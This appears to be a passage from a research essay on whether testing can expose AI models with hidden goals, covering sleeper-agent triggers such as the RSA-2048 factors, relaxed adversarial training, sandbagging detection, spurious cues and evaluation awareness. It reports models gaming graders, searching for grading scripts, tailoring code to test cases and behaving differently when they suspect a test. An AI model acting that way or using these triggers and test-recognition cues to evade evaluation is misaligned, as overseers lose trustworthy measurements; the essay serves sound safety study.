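The agent that searched needlessly was not hiding anything, so anyone who put the label on a maths problem could have seen the effect, even outside a test. Testing is much harder if a system is trying to conceal a goal, because it can behave well on anything that looks like a test. The tester then has to vary whether the situation looks like a test.

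Behaviour alone may not show which kind of problem a system has. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, summarised in FAR.AI's *All Publications*, one team tried to detect models that another team had made to underperform on purpose. Neither methods that used only the models' outputs nor simple methods that looked inside the models could consistently distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary poor performance. Further training designed to bring out a model's abilities reliably restored its performance. That is encouraging for tests of ability, where researchers can train for a higher score, but it is less clear what they would train for to bring out a concealed goal.

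Hubinger considers a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects a sign that training is over. The best sign is one that the model can easily check but nobody can produce during training. The standard example is the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody can factor. If someone published the factors years later, the model could start to misbehave.

RSA-2048 is still a safe choice for such a model. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, listed the number as unfactored on 1 December 2026. The public record was 896 bits, less than half the length of RSA-2048. Weis found the two factors of the 896-bit number with the AI model Claude on 19 September and published them in *RSA-896* (2026). It was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work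 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (30 graphics processors running for a year). *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring RSA-2048 with the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work. The site warns that this is a rough extrapolation, but even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, nobody could afford the computation.

Before September, a tester could not have triggered a model that responds to the factors of RSA-896. Now the tester can copy them from a web page. Hubinger's 2019 examples also include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, chosen because nobody knew whether one existed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof in November 2026, found with Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The proof is 17 million lines of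 code, which is probably too long to paste into a test, but testers now know that such an input is possible.

Hubinger also suggests that the date could be a trigger, which would involve no difficult mathematics. A model trained on web text could wait until its input seems to come from 2030. A tester can easily type "2030", but inventing several years of convincing news to go with it would be much harder.

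All of this assumes that training could produce such a model, which Hubinger calls "a complicated question". Training cannot directly reward a response to a trigger that never appears in it. The more worrying possibility is that a model capable of planning already has some other goal and works out that waiting would help achieve it.

### Describing a situation instead of building it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to train against inputs that nobody can produce. The adversary describes a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and a judge decides whether the model would behave unacceptably in it. If so, training penalises the model. The description is called a pseudo-input. Hubinger's paper develops this idea under the name relaxed adversarial training.

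Christiano set two conditions for the method. The adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that exposes the model easily, if one exists. A good model must also be able to pass, which means excluding descriptions such as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", since any model would fail on that one by definition.

Hubinger prefers to allow every description and weigh it by how likely it is to come true. For a description α, the risk that the model misbehaves on a given input is approximately

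max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

where both probabilities refer to inputs the model will meet in actual use. Suppose the factors of RSA-2048 will turn up in one input in ten million, and the model is certain to misbehave when they do. The risk is then one in ten million per input, or about 100 incidents in a billion inputs. A description such as "an input on which the model does harm" is now allowed, but it doesn't help much. The second probability is 1 by definition, so all the difficulty has moved into estimating the first.

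The judge must recognise unacceptable behaviour, estimate how often each situation will arise, and predict what the model would do in situations where nobody can run it. Hubinger proposes a human judge who can consult the model itself, perhaps through many rounds of questions. This gives the judge access to what the model knows, but it also makes the judge rely on the system under suspicion. Hubinger suggests consulting an older version of the model that people already trust, and checking the model often enough that it cannot learn to deceive the judge between checks.

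In ordinary adversarial testing, a failed search for counterexamples counts in the model's favor. Hubinger's more cautious judge starts out uncertain and accepts a model only after seeing enough of the model's internal workings to know that it would have detected a problem. An opaque model would therefore fail even if no adversary had ever made it misbehave. For Hubinger, the most critical question is whether a model can be transparent enough to pass while remaining competitive with other models.

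The method clearly helps an adversary who can name a cue but cannot vary it. It helps less when the adversary has never suspected the cue, since people can't describe a situation they haven't thought of. Tools that show which factors a model's decisions depend on might help in that case. There is some reason to hope that they would work even on ordinary inputs. Training develops only the abilities that a model uses during training, so a model that pursues a proxy competently should be using much of the same machinery on those inputs. But as the heat maps and synthetic images showed, a tool can point to a cue that people still can't recognise.

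### Relying on a forecast

One way to build the judge would be to train a second model to forecast what the first would do in a dangerous situation. A classifier would check each forecast for signs of a proxy goal. Whenever it found any, training would penalise the first model, and the process would repeat. Nobody would have to put the first model in the dangerous situation to test it.

The classifier's only input is the forecast, so if forecasts leave out the evidence of a proxy goal, the classifier will approve a system that still has one. Training may make this more likely, because it rewards any change that makes the forecast look better, even if the system's behaviour in the forecast situation stays the same.

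So the scheme needs a forecaster that people can trust about events they cannot observe. Getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers can test a forecaster in safe situations, but one that reports what would happen and one that reports whatever its checkers would believe may do equally well there, because they differ only where the checkers would be wrong. Reporting what the checkers would believe is therefore a hidden proxy goal for the forecaster, much as satisfying the engineer is for the bug-fixing agent.

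This objection is strongest for situations that nobody can imitate. Researchers can stage many dangerous situations in a sandbox, a closed environment where the system's actions have no outside effects, and compare the forecasts with what the system does. That may be enough for an accidental proxy, but a system that conceals its goal might recognise the sandbox. The forecasts would then match its behaviour there, and both would be misleading.

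### Whether every rival needs a counterexample

The elimination table may make the situation look worse than it is. Infinitely many goals fit any set of training data, but training does not select among them at random. If training strongly favours the intended goal, a system can learn that goal without seeing counterexamples to most of its rivals.

Yang and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support. They tried three cues that suggest searching, such as the source label, and three that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook. They attached each cue to all the factual questions in some training runs and to all the maths problems in others. Nothing in any run contradicted the rule "use this tool when the cue is present", yet the agent learned a strong version of it in only one of the four combinations of cue type and question type.

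The table shows the largest increase in needless tool use when the researchers added a cue at test time. Needless tool use means searching on maths problems for cues attached to factual questions, and running Python on factual questions for cues attached to maths problems. A negative figure is a decrease.

| What the cue suggests | Questions it was attached to | Largest increase after training with the cue (points) | Largest increase after training without it (points) |
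|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Factual | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| Programming | Factual | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Programming | Maths | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Searching | Maths | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the agent became much better at the factual questions during training but hardly improved at the maths problems, so it may not have learned to use Python reliably enough to associate a cue with it. Second, a cue seems to have more effect if its meaning fits the tool. The evidence comes from one fairly small language model, with a single training run for each condition, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

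The experiment shows that an agent can fail to learn a rule that fits its training data perfectly, but not that training favors the rule people intended. The agent ignored some irrelevant cues because they were hard to learn or did not fit the tool, and it could ignore a relevant cue for the same reasons. It is mildly encouraging that the cues it did use were ones a person might guess, since a source label suggests searching. Image classifiers are less encouraging because they seem to learn faint patterns that mean nothing to people.

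People can also influence which rule a system learns by changing the reward. Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and took half a point off the agent's reward for each unnecessary one. The judge's instructions did not mention the cues, and the cues still appeared only on factual questions. With this reward, the agent searched on no more than 0.3% of the maths problems, even when the cue was present. But the researchers reported this result only for maths problems, so the agent may have learned to search less in general. The method also requires a judge that can tell when a tool is necessary, which is much easier to judge for a web search than for a decision whose effects nobody can see.

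For the bug-fixing agent, a strong reason to think that training favours the intended goal would matter more than any number of failed attacks. Suppose the company had grounds to give the hidden proxy a starting weight of 1% instead of 20%, and the intended goal 69%. Ruling out the visible proxy would then leave the intended goal at about 99%. Those grounds would have to come from research on which goal training produces when several fit the same data, because the attacks would fail in the same way under either set of weights.

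## Whether more capable models use more cues that people miss

As models improve, a failed attack could become more reassuring or less so. A more capable model may use the real evidence so well that spurious cues rarely determine its answer, but it may also detect many spurious cues that a weaker model would miss.

Both effects fit the earlier example of one strong cue and a thousand faint pixels. The first row of the table repeats the numbers from that example. In the second row, the model reads the strong cue twice as clearly. In the third, it also picks up ten times as many faint pixels.

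| Strength of the strong cue | Faint pixels | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 69% |
| 4 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 7% |

The best classifier gives each faint pixel the same weight in all three rows. Clearer evidence makes that weight almost harmless, but the extra pixels make it decisive again. Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish the last two models.

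How many hidden cues a model can detect is a separate question from how much its answers depend on them. The diagnostic networks, for example, encoded patients' race but seemed to make little use of it. Researchers can test detection by asking the model about a cue or by training a small add-on to read it from the model's internal features. To test dependence, they have to change the cue and see what happens to the answer.

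### Human-like preferences and different mistakes

Large image models appear to have become much more like people. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018 chose shape over texture 22% of the time, while some recent models choose shape about as often as people do. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that models trained on more data are better at joining the fragments of a broken outline the way people do. In the 2025 texture study, CLIP handled shuffled photos about as well as people did.

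Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, also looked at whether models and people fail on the same images. The measure is called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images that the model and a person both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The images were distorted in various ways, and people saw each one for a fifth of a second.

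| | Error consistency with people | Chooses shape over texture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| The same OpenCLIP model, shown blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

ViT-22B, a very large network, relies on shape almost as much as people do but makes rather different mistakes. Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, relies on shape even more than people do, but it also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images for OpenCLIP, its reliance on shape rose from 60% to 96% without retraining. So Imagen may resemble people mainly because it never receives the detail that other models use.

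The blurring experiment also roughly tests whether a model relies on fine detail. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell six points when blurring removed that detail, so it had presumably been using some of it, although the blurred images may also have been unlike those it was trained on.

Error consistency (κ) is harder to interpret. Suppose a person gets 72% of images right and a model gets 95%. Even if every image the model gets wrong is one the person also gets wrong, they agree on only 77% of images. Chance alone would give 69.8%, so κ cannot exceed 0.24. A very accurate model will therefore look unlike people on this measure whatever cues it uses. This does not explain ViT-22B's score, because accuracies of 72% and 80% would allow a κ of up to 0.78. *LAION-C* (2025), a harder test for models trained on web-scale data, found values between 0.15 and 0.45.

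Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must be using features that people do not use. Accuracy alone doesn't seem enough to show this, since a model could also outperform people by using the same features with fewer mistakes, especially if those people get only a glimpse, whereas a human adversary can look for as long as they like.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that scaling up networks now makes them less like human vision. For years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. This trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers also had people highlight the parts of a photo that matter for recognising the object, and compared the highlights with heat maps from each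 network. A network trained to resist perturbations matched best. More accurate networks matched much less well, and some used backgrounds and watermarks.

Heat maps are weak evidence of which cues a network relies on, as Adebayo and colleagues found, and a network can differ from a monkey's brain without using anything spurious. People can also see a watermark, so they could find that cue with a hint. But the reversal counts against the idea that more accuracy automatically brings more human-like vision. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to match people's highlights, the networks became more human-like in several ways, so developers may be able to achieve this if they aim for it.

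### Ironing out the squiggles

In 2018, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether more computing power would solve this kind of problem. Yudkowsky expected models trained by gradient descent, the standard method, to keep "weird squiggles", special inputs that look ordinary but on which the model departs from what people intended. He expected no feasible amount of computing power to remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a bigger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

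*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, revisits the disagreement and describes an experiment in which a network learned the wrong boundary despite excellent test results. Researchers trained the network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. A person who measured the points' distances from the centre would soon have noticed that there were only two. After a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was a stretched sphere that cut through the real ones in most directions, so there were still points it would misclassify.

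The essay's evidence for Christiano's view comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small perturbations, then searched for larger ones that would still change the classifiers' answers. The ones they found also changed people's answers. These perturbations had sizes of up to 30, while two ordinary photos typically differ by about 130 on the same scale. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. The classifiers had apparently learned to rely on much the same features as people. The essay tentatively concludes that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible.

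In the comments, one reader objected that networks put too much weight on fine detail, and that adversarial training merely patches the symptoms. Another replied that the first point had turned out false at scale. The first reader then asked whether scale itself had fixed the problem, or whether researchers had deliberately corrected it while scaling up.

The later results mostly justify the question. OpenCLIP is a large model, but it chose shape only 60% of the time until its images were blurred. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a stronger preference for shape in models whose training imitated how children's vision develops. In the same study, a model trained to resist perturbations had a shape preference well below the human range. Gaziv and colleagues' classifiers also had special training, so their result supports what Christiano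 said about adversarial training but does not show that reliance on fine detail disappears with scale alone.

### Shortcuts that developers did not foresee

Recent language models and agents find another kind of shortcut. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the grading script during a test, under names like "grader.py", and reason about what the grader will reward. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that tried to cheat by reaching the testing system from outside when a setup error made its task impossible.

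peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a programming task with known flaws in its scoring. The model moved work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed, and tailored its solution to the test cases.

A person who read the scoring code could find flaws like these, so they are more like the rings in Go than like faint pixels. They support the second position in one respect, because a capable agent can find a shortcut during a task that no search of its training data would have revealed. As agents get better at reading code, they should find more flaws that the people who wrote the tests overlooked. Whether they exploit those flaws depends on their training. By peralice's count, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model.

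### The marks of a test

The style of a test case is a particularly awkward cue for human adversaries, because everything they write is part of a test. Their cases may share a style, such as a tidy scenario with an obvious temptation, and a model that recognises it could behave well on all of them and differently elsewhere. The people who questioned Clever Hans had the same difficulty, since they supplied the cue themselves.

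In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can recognise a test. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. For each model they used the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a sample. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing would give 0.5). The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

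This measures what models can detect when asked, and they may not consider the question otherwise. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

While checking their method, Li and colleagues found that a spurious cue affected the models' judgements. Six models rated how test-like real conversations between users and various chatbots seemed, and all six gave the lowest ratings to conversations with Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of chatbot explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, although it has no bearing on whether a conversation is real. The effect came mainly from the chatbots' style, and it persisted when the researchers replaced the last nine messages with new ones. A human tester would probably not think to vary which chatbot wrote the replies.

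Making a scenario more lifelike is not enough either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the setting in giving a test away. Another approach, which Li and colleagues attribute to OpenAI researchers, is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. That removes most of the tester's style, but real conversations may seldom contain the situations that testers worry about most. As with the factors of RSA-2048, a real situation can be easier to recognise than to produce.

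Models' ability to recognize evaluations seems to develop early. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) detected it in the internal activations of all six open models examined. In the family whose training stages were public, it was present before the model had learned to follow instructions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it grows with model size.

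### Suspecting a test and acting on it

Some models often say they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This rate measures how often a model voices the suspicion, but not what the model would have done without that suspicion.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But Bharadwaj describes work by AISI and the company Goodfire in which such remarks were associated with inflated safety scores. Hobbhahn also reports that suppressing a model's awareness of the test led to more covert harmful behaviour, while increasing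 that awareness led to less. These studies used different models and tests, so they may all be right.

The clearest recent change between model versions is in a small experiment by peralice, who gave Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Anyone reading the prompt would also notice the added line, so the experiment doesn't test whether models use cues that people miss. Still, its design is right for measuring how much a model relies on a cue, because the task stayed the same and only the added line changed.

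A model's statements about its suspicions are a poor substitute for this. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when they seemed to be in a test. After they removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use still differed by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model the difference was 65 points. The models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so the result shows only that a model's behaviour can differ from what its words suggest. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found such a difference in a real incident, where the model often attacked people in situations in which, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

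Anthropic's audit of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, examined the model's internals. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of the transcripts, the auditors connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anyone deciding how far to trust good behaviour on human-written cases would need to know both, and would have to find out by running the same cases with the known signs of a test removed.
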